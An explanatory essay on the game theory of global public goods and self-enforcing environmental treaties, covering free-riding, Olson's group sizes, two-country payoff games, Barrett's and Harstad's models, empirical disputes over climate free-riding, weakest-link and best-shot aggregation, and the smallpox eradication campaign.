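# Game theory of global public goods and self-enforcing environmental agreements

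## Global public goods, free-riding and treaties that no one can enforce

A global public good benefits all countries, none of which can be excluded from it, and one country's use leaves no less for the others. The usual example is a stable climate. Another is the ozone layer, which absorbs harmful ultraviolet radiation in the upper atmosphere. Every country benefits from such a good no matter who provides it, so each has a reason to leave providing it to others. A government can address this problem within its own borders through taxes and laws. No body has that power over states, so they have to rely on treaties, which last only if their members want to keep them. Economists call a treaty that every member prefers to keep without outside enforcement a self-enforcing agreement. They study these agreements with game theory, the mathematics of decisions whose results depend on what others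 decide.

### What makes a good public

Nordhaus (2018) described two properties of a public good in *Climate change*, a Nobel Prize lecture in economics. Supplying it to one more person costs nothing (nonrivalry), and nobody can keep others from enjoying it (nonexcludability). He described climate change as an externality, a cost or benefit that falls on others and that market prices leave out. A tonne of carbon dioxide from one country warms all countries. The benefits of abatement, the amount by which a country cuts its pollution, also reach other countries. The country that abates pays the full cost but receives a small fraction of the benefit, so even a perfectly democratic government that considered only its own citizens would do very little.

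Free-riding means enjoying what others provide while contributing less than one's share. The economist Scott Barrett's *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement* (2008) gives an early example. In 1988 a conference in Toronto called for a 20 per cent cut in global carbon dioxide emissions by 2005. Austria, Denmark, Italy and Luxembourg each pledged to make that cut at home. None of them did, and by 2004 global emissions had risen 32 per cent. Free-riding is the obvious explanation, though a government can also miss a target because the policy is unpopular or badly run.

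Two neighbouring kinds of good need different treatment.

| Kind of good | Can a country be shut out? | Does one country's use leave less for others? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public good | No | No | A stable climate |
| Club good | Yes | Hardly, until the club is crowded | Low tariffs among members of a trade agreement |
| Common-pool resource | Only with difficulty | Yes | Tuna that migrate between countries' waters |

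A club can exclude outsiders from its benefits, which is why trade agreements are easier to sustain than climate agreements. Governments can sometimes restrict access to a common-pool resource too, such as a fishery, but they can't do this with the atmosphere. *International Cooperation and the International Commons* (Barrett, 1999) describes how Iceland widened its claim to the surrounding fishery from three miles to four in 1930, and then in steps to two hundred miles in 1975. Other countries eventually accepted the claim, which let Iceland keep foreign boats away and manage the stock better.

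The labels "public good" and "common-pool problem" can overlap. *On International Cooperation* (Harstad, 2024) analyses climate change as a common-pool problem that unfolds over time, because greenhouse gases build up in a stock that all countries share. A country that emits more today leaves the others with a larger stock, and they may respond by emitting less later. Each country can therefore shift part of the burden of cutting emissions onto the others, which makes the outcome without an agreement worse than a single-period calculation suggests.

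### Four games between two countries

A game consists of players, the choices open to them, and a payoff for each player in every possible outcome. Here a country's payoff is its benefits minus its costs, given what all countries do. A dominant strategy is a choice that gives a player a higher payoff than any alternative, whatever the other players choose. A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices, one for each player, such that no player can gain by changing only its own choice.

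In *Game theory and climate diplomacy*, DeCanio and Fremstad (2013) examined all 144 games in which two countries each choose to abate or pollute and rank the four outcomes from 4 (best) to 1 (worst). They kept the 25 in which both countries prefer joint abatement to joint pollution and each country's pollution hurts the other. Ranks are enough for this purpose because the order of the payoffs matters and their size does not, as CORE Econ's *Strategic interactions and social dilemmas* notes of a similar game between the United States and China. Four of the 25 games cover most of the discussion about treaties. In each cell below, country A's rank comes first and country B's second.

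**Prisoner's dilemma**

| | B abates | B pollutes |
|---|---|---|
| A abates | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| A pollutes | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If country B abates, country A gets a payoff of 4 by polluting and 3 by abating. If B pollutes, A gets 2 by polluting and 1 by abating. Polluting is therefore A's dominant strategy, and B faces the same payoffs. Both pollute and get 2 each, although each would get 3 if both abated. Promising to abate doesn't change this outcome, since each country still gains by breaking its promise.

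An agreement on a problem of this kind has to change the payoffs. In a text for the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO), Barrett used a penalty of 2 for polluting. If the ranks above are read as amounts, the penalty lowers A's payoffs from polluting to 2 and 0, below the 3 and 1 from abating, so abating becomes dominant. But it is hard to find someone to impose the penalty. Paying countries to stay also has a weakness. DeCanio and Fremstad pointed out that once governments know that money goes to those who threaten to defect, all of them have a reason to threaten.

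**Stag hunt**

| | B abates | B pollutes |
|---|---|---|
| A abates | 4, 4 | 1, 3 |
| A pollutes | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

The stag hunt is named after a story of Rousseau's about two hunters who can catch a stag together or a hare each alone. In this game, joint abatement is the best outcome for both countries, and neither has a dominant strategy. The two Nash equilibria are joint abatement and joint pollution. If both countries abate, neither wants to stop, so the agreement needs trust but no penalties. A country that abates alone gets 1, while polluting guarantees at least 2, so a government will pollute if it fears the other will. Diplomats have to give each side good reason to expect the other to abate.

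Researchers disagree about whether climate change is a stag hunt. DeCanio and Fremstad argued that it is if the risk of catastrophe is severe enough, because any major economy that kept polluting would then endanger everyone, including itself, and free-riding would lose its appeal. Barrett cautioned against this kind of reasoning in general. He wrote that many international problems do resemble coordination games like the stag hunt, but that climate change and ozone depletion share the essential features of the prisoner's dilemma. Much depends on the size of the country. The emissions of the United States or China could plausibly decide whether the world reaches a catastrophe. For most of the other 190 or so states, the danger is nearly the same whatever they do, so their best outcome is still to let others cut emissions.

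**Chicken**

| | B abates | B pollutes |
|---|---|---|
| A abates | 3, 3 | 2, 4 |
| A pollutes | 4, 2 | 1, 1 |

In the game of chicken, two drivers race towards each other and the one who swerves loses. In the environmental version, joint pollution is the worst outcome for both countries, so each would rather abate alone than let the damage happen, but would prefer that the other do it. In both Nash equilibria one country abates and the other pollutes. Some abatement is therefore likely even without a treaty, but the countries disagree over who should pay for it. Two very cautious governments might both abate, since abating guarantees each a payoff of at least 2, but either could then do better by polluting. An agreement has to divide the burden and discourage countries from holding out until another gives way.

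**Harmony**

| | B abates | B pollutes |
|---|---|---|
| A abates | 4, 4 | 3, 2 |
| A pollutes | 2, 3 | 1, 1 |

Abating is the dominant strategy for both countries, so both abate and get their best outcome. An agreement adds little beyond spreading information and settling practical details.

DeCanio and Fremstad suggested that the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty under which countries phase out chemicals that destroy ozone, may have succeeded because countries faced this easy kind of game. Barrett (1997), in *A Theory of International Cooperation*, similarly concluded that the benefit of a ban was so large relative to its cost that every industrial country would have wanted one even if no other country followed. Negotiators still had to attract poorer countries and stop production from moving to states outside the treaty. DeCanio and Fremstad doubted that climate change is the same kind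 of game, since twenty years of talks had produced so little.

### Why large groups provide too little

Two-player tables leave out the number of countries. Barrett gave an example with five. Each country that cooperates loses 4 and adds 3 to the payoff of each of the five, itself included. Cooperating therefore lowers a country's own payoff by 1 and raises the combined payoff of the other four by 12. If all five cooperate, each gets 11. A country that drops out while the others cooperate gets 12. If all five drop out for this reason, each gets 0.

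The economist Mancur Olson had made the general argument three decades earlier. *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) argued that people with a shared interest will not necessarily act on it, contrary to common belief. Part of his evidence was that no major state in modern history had supported itself on voluntary contributions, despite patriotism and the obvious usefulness of courts and police.

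Olson asks when one member of a group would gain from paying for a shared good alone. Let *V* be the good's value to the whole group, *C* its cost, and *F* the fraction of the value that goes to that member. The member gains if *F* × *V* is greater than *C*, or equivalently if *F* is greater than *C*/*V*. If a good is worth 100 to the group and costs 20, a member who receives more than a fifth of the benefit will buy it without help. In a group of twenty equal members, each would receive only 5 for spending 20, so nobody buys it.

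The same fraction determines how much a willing member buys. The group does best by adding to the good until one more unit costs as much as it is worth to all members together. A single member counts only their own benefit and stops earlier, so even a good that somebody provides alone tends to fall short of what the group would want.

Olson sorted groups by these incentives. In a "privileged" group, at least one member gains enough to provide the good alone. In an "intermediate" group, no member does, but the members are few enough to notice who contributes, so they may or may not organise. A "latent" group is so large that no one notices if one member doesn't contribute. Its members will act only under coercion or for a reward that only contributors receive, which Olson called a selective incentive. The costs of bargaining and organising also grow with the number of members.

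A group with one very large member is more likely to get a public good than a group of equals, but the large member then carries more than its share, because its contribution already gives the others as much as they would have provided for themselves. Olson called this the "exploitation" of the great by the small and thought it could explain why large countries bear so much of the cost of NATO and the United Nations. The industrial countries' readiness to ban ozone-destroying chemicals on their own fits his description of a privileged group.

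Even on Olson's account, large groups can sometimes provide public goods. If a good is fully nonrival, newcomers do not reduce its value to a member who was already willing to pay for it, so that member has no reason to stop. Olson conceded this in a footnote but thought the case trivial in practice, because large groups usually want goods that cost far more than they are worth to any one member. Barrett later formalized Olson's claim without giving "small" a fixed meaning. Depending on costs and benefits, full cooperation can fail among three countries or succeed among two hundred.

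### Joining, complying and leaving

States cannot solve the free-rider problem by submitting to a common authority, as Olson's taxpayers do. Nordhaus noted that under international law, a majority of countries cannot make the rest share the work. A state injured by a broken treaty can go to the International Court of Justice, but the FAO text explains that nobody can force the offender to appear or accept punishment. Barrett observed that treaties are voluntary in two ways, since a state may decline to join, or may join and then fail to do what it promised. It may also withdraw. *Long-Term Climate Treaties with a Refunding Club* follows Hovi and colleagues in distinguishing three tasks for a treaty's designers: getting countries to ratify deep commitments, to comply with them, and to remain in the treaty.

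The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which *Combating climate change with matching-commitment agreements* quotes, obliges parties to perform a treaty in good faith once it is in force, but no comparable norm obliges a state to become a party.

Countries may refuse to join a treaty, or join and then not comply, and both happened with the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 treaty that set emission limits for industrial countries. The United States did not ratify it. Canada ratified it and promised to bring its emissions 6 per cent below their 1990 level, but in 2005 they were about 30 per cent above that target, according to Barrett's 2008 article.

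The ability to leave a treaty limits how severely it can punish cheating, because a member can withdraw if the penalty outweighs the benefits of membership. Barrett's example of a treaty that can punish members without driving them out is the World Trade Organization. In 2002 the United States put tariffs on imported steel, and the organisation's panels found that they broke its rules. The European Union prepared tariffs on politically sensitive American goods such as Florida citrus fruit, and the United States lifted the steel tariffs shortly before the European ones were due to start in December 2003. The United States never considered withdrawing from the organisation, since outsiders can lose the low tariffs that members enjoy.

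Economists disagree about whether it is harder to get countries to join a treaty or to comply with it. Barrett held that the main obstacle is free-riding by countries that stay out. The worst a cheating member can do is behave as if it had left, so a threat strong enough to keep it from leaving will also keep it from cheating. Harstad thought compliance could be the harder problem, because a country joins once but decides every day whether to comply, and a cheat can expect the others to keep their promises until they find out. Barrett's model of joining assumes that all countries can observe one another's actions, while Harstad's argument allows cheating to go unnoticed for a time. Where cheating is easy to hide, Harstad's argument is stronger, and the treaty depends partly on monitoring.

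A treaty can also achieve high membership and good compliance by requiring almost nothing. When Barrett wrote in 2008, all but four states belonged to the United Nations' climate convention of 1992 and compliance was perfect, but the convention did not require anyone to cut emissions. An effective treaty has to achieve participation, compliance and substantial cuts together.

### The order of questions

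Judging an agreement starts with what each government gains and loses, and which game these payoffs form. It also requires knowing how contributions combine, because a good that depends on everyone's total effort creates different incentives from one that a single country can supply or spoil. One can then calculate how many countries will stay in the agreement. In simple models the number is often very small, and Harstad notes a common case in which at most three countries take part.

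If too few countries would join a treaty, negotiators can change the depth and length of its commitments or the number of members needed for it to take effect, pay reluctant countries, or tie membership to trade. They also have to consider whether the risk of a sudden disaster changes countries' incentives, and whether several smaller agreements would work better than one global treaty. Once a treaty is in force, the remaining empirical question is whether its members behaved differently than they would have without it.

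## Writing down the payoffs and naming the game

In a game about a pollution treaty, the players are usually governments, and each chooses how much to abate. The payoffs are the hardest part to specify, because they depend on what a tonne of abatement costs each country and how much that country benefits from it.

### A running example with ten countries

Suppose that *n* identical countries share a pollution problem. Country *i* abates an amount *a*ᵢ, and *A* is the total that all countries abate. The payoff of country *i* is

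*c* × *A* − *b* × *a*ᵢ² / 2

Here *c* is what each country gains from one unit of abatement, wherever it takes place, and *b* sets how fast costs rise. The next unit costs *b* × *a*ᵢ, so the first units cost little and later ones cost more. Harstad writes the same payoffs in terms of emissions. The two versions differ only by a constant if abatement is what a country would emit if pollution did no harm, minus what it does emit.

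As in Olson's account, a country acting alone stops at *c*/*b*, where the next unit would cost it as much as it would gain. Under full cooperation, each country provides *nc*/*b*. With *n* = 10 and *b* = *c* = 1, these amounts are 1 and 10.

| What the countries do | Total abatement | Payoff to a country that abates 1 | Payoff to a country that abates 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All abate 1 (no agreement) | 10 | 9.5 | – |
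| All abate 10 (full cooperation) | 100 | – | 50 |
| Nine abate 10, one abates 1 | 91 | 90.5 | 41 |
| One abates 10, nine abate 1 | 19 | 18.5 | −31 |

Without an agreement, each country abates 1 unit and gets a benefit of 10 at a cost of 0.5, for a net payoff of 9.5. Under full cooperation, each abates 10 units and gets a benefit of 100 at a cost of 50, for a net payoff of 50. If one country cuts its abatement to 1 unit while the other nine continue to abate 10, total abatement is 91 units. That country's payoff rises to 90.5, and each of the others' falls to 41. If only one country abates 10 units and the rest abate 1, its payoff is −31.

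Full cooperation gives each country (*n* − 1)²*c*²/2*b* more than it gets without an agreement. A country gains the same amount by going back to what it would do without an agreement while the rest cooperate, so the temptation to free-ride grows exactly as fast as the reward for cooperating. With *c*²/*b* = 1, the amount is 0.5 for two countries and 40.5 for ten.

The values of *b* and *c* affect the size of these payoffs but never their order. The prisoner's dilemma is built into the formula, which assumes that contributions add up and that every unit is worth the same. Anyone who applies the formula to a real problem has to check those assumptions first.

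### Barrett's game with two choices

Barrett simplified the problem further by letting each of *N* countries either cooperate or defect. Let *z* be the number that cooperate. Barrett used the letters *b*, *c* and *d* for the payoffs, and Greek letters keep them apart from the running example:

- a country that defects gets β*z*
- a country that cooperates gets −γ + δ*z*

The cost of cooperating is γ. Each cooperating country adds β to the payoff of every defector and δ to the payoff of every cooperator, including itself. The game is a prisoner's dilemma under three conditions:

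- Defecting is always better for a single country: β*z* > −γ + δ(*z* + 1), where *z* counts the other countries that cooperate and can be anything from 0 to *N* − 1.
- Every country gains when another one cooperates, so β and δ are both positive.
- The combined payoff rises with each country that cooperates: −γ + 2δ*z* > β(2*z* − *N*) for every *z* from 0 to *N*.

Barrett also assumed that δ is at least as large as β. If the two are equal, the conditions reduce to β < γ < *N*β, so cooperating costs a country more than it gets back but less than all countries gain together. The running example fits this pattern if each country can abate only 1 or 10. Measured from the no-agreement payoff of 9.5, β and δ are both 9 and γ is 49.5, which lies between 9 and 90.

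Without Barrett's restrictions, the same formulas can produce all four games introduced earlier for two countries. When *z* others cooperate, a country gains δ − γ + (δ − β)*z* by joining them. The numbers below are for five countries.

| β, γ, δ | Gain from cooperating if no other country does | Gain if the other four do | Game |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 4, 3 | −1 | −1 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 3, 5, 4 | −1 | 3 | Stag hunt |
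| 4, 1, 2 | 1 | −7 | Chicken |
| 3, 2, 3 | 1 | 1 | Harmony |

An analyst can learn a good deal about the game by asking whether a government would act if no others did, and whether it would act if all the others did. If the answer to both questions is no, although all would be better off acting together, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. A government that would act only if the others did suggests a stag hunt. For example, a common technical standard may be worth little to a country that adopts it alone and a lot once others have it.

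### Free-riding over time

In the running example, no country's best choice depends on what the others do. This changes if each extra tonne does more harm than the one before and governments can respond to one another. In Harstad's model, countries first invest in clean energy and then decide how much to emit. A country with more wind power burns less fuel. That leaves a smaller stock of greenhouse gases, so an extra tonne does less harm, and the other countries emit more.

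The offset can be large. In Harstad's one-period example, damage grows with the square of the stock. With ten countries and both coefficients set to 1, one more unit of clean capacity cuts the investor's own emissions by 10/11 of a unit, but each of the nine other countries emits 1/11 more, so world emissions fall by only 1/11. Harstad calls private windmills public goods because the investor pays for them and everyone else uses part of the benefit to pollute.

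Governments foresee this response and invest less. To measure the harm, Harstad compares this outcome with a hypothetical one in which all countries fix their investments and emissions at the start, so none can react to the others. Emissions are still too high in that case, but investment is right for that level of emissions. When countries can react, they invest less, emit more and end up with lower payoffs. Over many periods, the others also invest more when one country stays dirty, which gives that country another reason to delay its own investment.

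In 1980, David Levhari and Leonard Mirman described the same pattern among countries that share a fishery. The pattern is not inevitable. Harstad notes that in 1993 Engelbert Dockner and Ngo Van Long found better outcomes when countries follow more complicated strategies. The basic model also leaves out technological spillovers. If one country's investment makes wind turbines cheaper everywhere, the others may build more of them.

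Fuel markets can produce a similar offset. Bourany and Rosenthal-Kay (2025) modelled a carbon tax that one country adopts alone. The tax reduces that country's demand for oil and gas, which lowers the world price. Countries without the tax then burn more, which economists call carbon leakage.

### Is climate change a free-rider problem?

These models all assume that a government weighs national benefits against national costs. Aklin and Mildenberger (2020), in *Prisoners of the Wrong Dilemma*, doubted that this explains climate policy. They reviewed quantitative data, archives and interviews with elites, and found the evidence for free-riding weak compared with the theory's influence. In their view, climate politics is mainly a distributive conflict over who gains and who loses, much of it within countries. They reasoned that if free-riding were the main obstacle, governments would match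 one another's policies and do nothing without a treaty, but the record of national policies supported neither expectation.

Kennard and Schnakenberg (2023), in *Comment*, replied that standard models of collective action imply neither of these things, so the tests don't show whether the models are right. The running example supports their argument. Without a treaty, each country abates 1 rather than nothing, and it abates 1 whether the others abate 0 or 10. In Harstad's version, a country even does less when another does more. Aklin and Mildenberger (2023) defended their position in a rejoinder, *The Persistent Absence of Empirical Evidence for Free-Riding in Global Climate Politics*.

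Kennard and Schnakenberg's point is sound, but it shows only that a poor test doesn't refute the theory. A better test needs a prediction that follows from free-riding but not from rival explanations. *Testing the free-rider hypothesis in climate policy* (Schmidt, Drupp and colleagues, 2022) uses one based on population. A government that cares only about its own people counts the damage done to each of them. If countries differ only in population, such a government's carbon price should therefore be proportional to its country's population. The United States has roughly thirty times as many people as Sweden, so its carbon price should be roughly thirty times as high. A government that cared about the whole world would set the same price whatever its country's population.

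Schmidt and colleagues compared carbon prices in 2020, weighted by the emissions they cover, with each country's share of world population. After controlling for income per person, projected climate damage per person and other differences, they found that more populous countries did not have higher prices. They also cited a survey of experts from the UN climate convention and the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, who on the whole rated opposition from special interests as the most important obstacle. Free-riding received high ratings from fewer experts than most other obstacles did.

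This is better evidence against the simple model than the absence of reciprocity, though it has limits. Governments also cut emissions with subsidies and regulations, which a carbon price does not capture. Domestic opposition and free-riding can also both hold down abatement. Suppose coal companies and motorists keep a country in the running example at zero abatement. Defeating them would raise its abatement to 1, which is all that its own interest justifies. Getting it to 10 would still take an agreement.

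In *Conditionality and the Politics of Climate Change*, Aklin, Buntaine and Mildenberger ran three experiments in ten of the largest emitting countries to test how voters respond to other countries' promises. Only unconditional pledges by one country raised public support for ambitious policy in others. In a prisoner's dilemma, one might instead expect an offer to do more if others do more to work better than a promise without conditions. Public opinion is not government policy, but negotiators who rely on conditional offers cannot assume that foreign voters will reward them.

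### What a large economy gains by acting alone

How much a country would abate alone depends on *c*, the benefit it gets from its own abatement. For climate change, economists estimate this as the domestic cost of carbon, which is the loss that one more tonne of carbon dioxide causes within that country. The social cost of carbon is the sum of these losses across all countries.

Bilal and Känzig (2025), in *Does Unilateral Decarbonization Pay For Itself?*, estimated the domestic cost of carbon at $226 a tonne for the United States and $216 for the European Union. The conventional way of measuring damage gave $22 and $28. They lowered the benefits of avoiding this damage somewhat because the cuts would be spread over the years, then compared them with the cost of each further step of decarbonization by 2050.

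| Damage estimate | Share of the US economy worth decarbonizing alone | Share of the EU economy |
|---|---|---|
| No climate damage | 23% | 23% |
| Conventional, from local temperature | 30% | 32% |
| Bilal and Känzig's, from global temperature | 86% | 84% |

The difference comes from how the studies measured damage. Earlier studies looked at how a country's output changed when that country was unusually warm or cool. In *The Macroeconomic Impact of Climate Change*, Bilal and Känzig (2024) looked at how output changed when the whole planet was unusually warm or cool, because global temperature better predicts droughts, storms and other extremes. In the latest version, they estimate that a permanent rise of 1°C lowers world output by over 20 per cent, compared with 1 to 3 per cent in earlier studies. They estimate the social cost of carbon at more than $1,200 a tonne, with a 95 per cent confidence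 interval from $399 to $2,015.

If these figures are right, the United States and the European Union have good reason to make most of their cuts whatever anyone else does, and for them the game is closer to harmony. Free-riding then could not explain why they have not made those cuts, which strengthens the case for looking at domestic politics. Most other countries would still have an incentive to free-ride, because the domestic cost of carbon scales with the size of the economy. A country with a tenth of American output would gain only about $23 for each tonne it cut. Bilal and Känzig accept that smaller economies may not benefit from acting alone and that international coordination still matters.

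They also acknowledge that the confidence bands are wide and that they applied an American cost curve to Europe because they lacked a comparable European one. Their calculation also holds other countries' emissions fixed. If other countries respond by emitting more, as in Harstad's model or because fuel gets cheaper, each tonne the United States cuts at home removes less than a tonne from the world total and is worth less than $226.

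Curtin and Burgess (2026), in *The empirically inscrutable climate-economy relationship*, argued more fundamentally that economists cannot reliably estimate the economic damage from climate change using historical data, because the effect differs between places and changes as countries grow richer. In a thread on the paper, Curtin criticized Bilal and Känzig's method for treating a tenth of a degree of warming from El Niño, a periodic warming of the Pacific, as equivalent to a tenth of a degree of climate change. El Niño also shifts rainfall and winds, and may affect output in ways that greenhouse warming would not. Curtin and Burgess found that results from the dataset behind the damage estimates depend on how El Niño is treated. A longer dataset gives steadier results but omits many of the countries most sensitive to climate.

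Bilal and Känzig report similar estimates when they exclude El Niño and volcanic eruptions, so the two teams disagree on a point that others can check. Curtin and Burgess do not dispute that carbon emissions do harm. The EDHEC Climate Institute considered the global method useful for checking whether local estimates miss shocks that hit all countries at once, but noted that it loses information about how countries differ. Writing down a game requires that information, because each country needs its own payoff. For now, the American domestic cost of carbon is better treated as a range from about $20 to more than $200 than as a single number.

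### Signs of a wrong diagnosis

The clearest sign that free-riding is not the only obstacle is that governments fail to take steps that would benefit them even if nobody else gained. On Bilal and Känzig's cost curve, decarbonizing 23 per cent of the economy pays for itself without counting any climate damage. Free-riding cannot explain why a country does not get that far. The likelier causes are industries that would lose, voters who distrust the policy, or a lack of money to invest. If small countries do as much as large ones, that also suggests that national self-interest does not determine the level of effort.

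The remedy depends on the cause. As Schmidt and colleagues point out, a government that fears losing factories and jobs to foreign competitors may need a border carbon adjustment, a charge on imports that matches its domestic carbon price. If a government is free-riding, trade sanctions against countries that stay out of the agreement might work better. Sanctions would be less effective when a government already wants to act but cannot get the policy through its parliament.

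Governments' stated motives are weak evidence of which game they are in, because they can make the same promises in a stag hunt and in a prisoner's dilemma. An analyst has to estimate whether a country would be better off abating once the others had started.

A treaty can also appear more successful than it was. If members had already made their cuts before it took effect, or if outsiders cut just as much, the game may have been close to harmony. Negotiators who copy such a treaty for a prisoner's dilemma will find that its rules do not hold countries to costly cuts.

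## Finding out how contributions combine

The running example adds up every country's abatement, so a tonne cut in Peru is worth as much as a tonne cut in Japan. This is right for carbon dioxide, but many other global public goods work differently. If one country fails to eliminate a contagious disease, extra vaccinations elsewhere cannot eradicate it. If one country deflects an asteroid, no other country needs to. Economists call the rule that determines how individual contributions combine an aggregation technology. How much a country can gain by free-riding depends on this rule.

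*From weakest-link to best-shot* (Hirshleifer 1983) compared the usual rule, which adds up all contributions, with two others. Under the weakest-link rule, the smallest contribution sets the amount of the good. The standard example is an island whose residents each build the stretch of sea wall along their own land, and the sea comes in over the lowest stretch, however high the others are. Under the best-shot rule, only the largest contribution counts, as when several batteries fire at one incoming missile and a single hit saves the city. Todd Sandler and other economists later added weights and thresholds, and Barrett added mutual restraint, which concerns what states should not do.

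### Six rules for the same three contributions

Suppose countries A, B and C contribute 1, 4 and 7 units. Let *q*ᵢ be the contribution of country *i* and *Q* the amount of the good that results.

| Rule | Formula | *Q* | Who can raise *Q* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | *Q* = sum of all *q*ᵢ | 12 | Any country |
| Weighted sum, with weights 2, 1 and 0.5 | *Q* = sum of all *w*ᵢ × *q*ᵢ | 9.5 | Any country, but a unit from A adds four times as much as a unit from C |
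| Weakest link | *Q* = min(*q*ᵢ) | 1 | Only A, until it reaches 4 |
| Best shot | *Q* = max(*q*ᵢ) | 7 | C with its next unit, A and B only by going above 7 |
| Threshold of 15 | *Q* = 1 if the sum is at least 15, otherwise 0 | 0 | Any country that adds the missing 3 units |
| Mutual restraint with a limit of 4 | *Q* = 1 if max(*q*ᵢ) is at most 4, otherwise 0 | 0 | Only C, by cutting back to 4 |

A country that can raise *Q* will do so only if its own gain exceeds its cost. Under the weakest-link rule, B and C waste 3 and 6 units, so they would do better to cut back to A's level of 1 or help A contribute more. Under the best-shot rule, A and B waste everything they spend. With the threshold, all 12 units achieve nothing unless someone adds 3 more, which a country will do if the good is worth more to it than those 3 units cost. This assumes that everyone knows the threshold, and cooperation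 is much harder when they don't.

Contributions need different weights when their effects depend on location. Wind carries the sulphur that causes acid rain, so a cut upwind of a forest protects it more than an equal cut downwind. In the last row of the table, the numbers stand for amounts of a harmful activity, such as nuclear tests. Mutual restraint describes the kind of action a treaty has to secure, but the harm can combine in different ways. The formula above fits a case where one violation spoils the good. If each test adds to the harm, the amounts should be summed instead.

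Applying three of these rules to the running example of ten identical countries, with *b* = *c* = 1, shows how much the incentives change.

| Rule | Without an agreement | Under full cooperation |
|---|---|---|
| Sum | Each provides 1 and gets 9.5 | Each provides 10 and gets 50 |
| Weakest link | All provide the same amount, anywhere from 0 to 1, and get between 0 and 0.5 | Each provides 1 and gets 0.5 |
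| Best shot | One provides 1 and gets 0.5, the others get 1 | One provides 10 and gets −40, the others get 10 |

Under the weakest-link rule, a country that provides more than the others bears the extra cost without any extra benefit. If all provide *q* and one country provides slightly less, it loses 1 in benefits and saves *q* in costs for each unit it cuts, so it has no reason to cut if *q* is 1 or lower. Every such common level is therefore an equilibrium. The best of these equilibria is also the full-cooperation outcome, so the countries are in a stag hunt and need only trust one another to reach it.

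The best-shot rule produces a game of chicken, because any of the ten countries could be the provider and each would prefer that another country did it. The provider also stops at 1, although ten times as much would be best for the group, because it would bear the whole cost of providing more. Hirshleifer concluded that, compared with the sum rule, underprovision tends to be milder under the weakest-link rule and worse under the best-shot rule. *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods* (Harrison and Hirshleifer, 1989) found the same ranking for free-riding in experiments where players moved in turn.

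### Why large groups fail at an easy game

Coordination is harder when players have to choose at the same time. In 1990 John Van Huyck, Raymond Battalio and Richard Beil published experiments in which each player chose a whole number from 1 to 7, and payoffs depended on the lowest number anyone chose. In the version that Weber (2006), in *Managing Growth to Achieve Efficient Coordination in Large Groups*, used, a player earned, in dollars,

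0.20 + 0.20 × (lowest number in the group) − 0.10 × (own number)

Each player earns 90 cents if everyone chooses 7 and 30 cents if everyone chooses 1. A player who chooses 7 while somebody else chooses 1 loses 30 cents. Weber compiled the results after five rounds of this and similar experiments.

| Group size | Number of groups | Lowest number was 7 | Lowest number was 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 37 | 86% | 5% |
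| 3 | 27 | 18% | 37% |
| 6 | 10 | 0% | 80% |
| 8 | 5 | 0% | 100% |
| 9 | 2 | 0% | 100% |
| 14–16 | 7 | 0% | 100% |

A little doubt about each player is enough to explain this. Suppose each of the other players independently chooses 7 with 90 per cent probability and otherwise chooses 1. Choosing 7 then pays more than choosing 1 only if the chance that all the others choose 7 is above one half. That chance is 90 per cent in a pair but 0.9¹⁵, or about 21 per cent, in a group of sixteen, so a sensible player in the larger group chooses 1.

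Weber found that groups can avoid this problem by starting small and growing slowly. Five groups that started with twelve members all ended up at 1. Other groups started with two members, who usually settled on high numbers, and then grew to twelve a few members at a time. When newcomers could see the group's record, several of these groups kept the lowest number above 1, and some kept it at 7. All the groups whose newcomers could not see the record fell to 1.

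For a treaty, this suggests starting with a few reliable countries and publishing what they do before admitting more. The players were students who could not talk to one another, whereas governments negotiate for years. But Weber noted that large groups have trouble even when they can communicate.

### Smallpox eradication

Eradicating a disease is the standard weakest-link case. Barrett (2003), in *Global Disease Eradication*, started from a result in epidemiology. Let *R*₀ be the number of people whom one infected person infects when nobody is immune. With a fully effective vaccine, a country eliminates the disease once it has immunized a share of 1 − 1/*R*₀ of its population. For polio *R*₀ is about 6, so the share is 83 per cent. If *p*ᵢ is the share that country *i* immunizes, the world eradicates the disease only if

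min(*p*₁, ..., *p*ₙ) ≥ 1 − 1/*R*₀

Contributions thus combine as a weakest link with a threshold. Vaccinating 99 per cent of people in one country does not make up for vaccinating only 60 per cent in another.

The World Health Organization (WHO) began an intensified campaign against smallpox in 1967, when the disease was still killing 1.5 to 2 million people a year. The last natural case came in October 1977. Miller, Barrett and Henderson, in *Control and Eradication*, estimate that the campaign cost $298 million, of which the countries that still had smallpox paid $200 million and international sources $98 million. They estimate the benefits at $1,420 million a year, about three quarters of it in developing countries. At a discount rate of 3 per cent, the benefits were 159 times the total cost and 483 times the international part. Barrett's 2003 paper gave a ratio of only about 90, which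 would still make eradication an excellent investment.

Rich countries had already eliminated smallpox at home but had to keep vaccinating in case travellers brought it back. This cost the United States about $150 million a year. Barrett (2004), in *Eradication versus control*, calculated that ending this expense was worth about $5 billion to the United States, or 50 times the entire international cost of the campaign. The United States would have gained even by paying that cost alone, which made the donors a privileged group in Olson's sense. The weakest links in this case needed help more than incentives. India also stood to gain far more than it spent, but it had tried to eliminate smallpox after 1959 and failed because it lacked the organization and expertise.

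Even so, the campaign nearly ran out of money. WHO's members approved the initial budget by a margin of two votes. In the first seven years, all donors together gave less than $200,000 a year in cash. The United States contributed the most, but the campaign needed other countries, especially Sweden, to close the gap. According to *Remarkable solutions to impossible problems*, Henderson, who led the campaign, observed that most endemic countries spent little more than they already had been to control the disease. Without those existing budgets, the campaign might have failed for lack of donations.

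Barrett (2007) pointed out in *The Smallpox Eradication Game* that theory predicted no free-riding, either in eliminating smallpox or in paying for the effort. Governments had reason to doubt that eradication would work, since an earlier campaign against malaria had cost more than $2 billion and failed. But donations stayed small even after the smallpox campaign had proved that its methods worked. A plausible explanation is that funding the campaign was a best-shot problem. Several rich countries would each have gained by covering the shortfall, so each could wait for another to do it.

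Other diseases may be harder to eradicate, because the last country to eliminate a disease does not always gain by doing so. Suppose eradication is worth 3 to each of 50 countries, and elimination costs the last country 5. The world would gain a net 145, but the last country would lose 2. Its incentive also weakens as other countries succeed, since fewer infections arrive from abroad. Barrett therefore argued that eradication can be a prisoner's dilemma, in which assurances that others will act are not enough.

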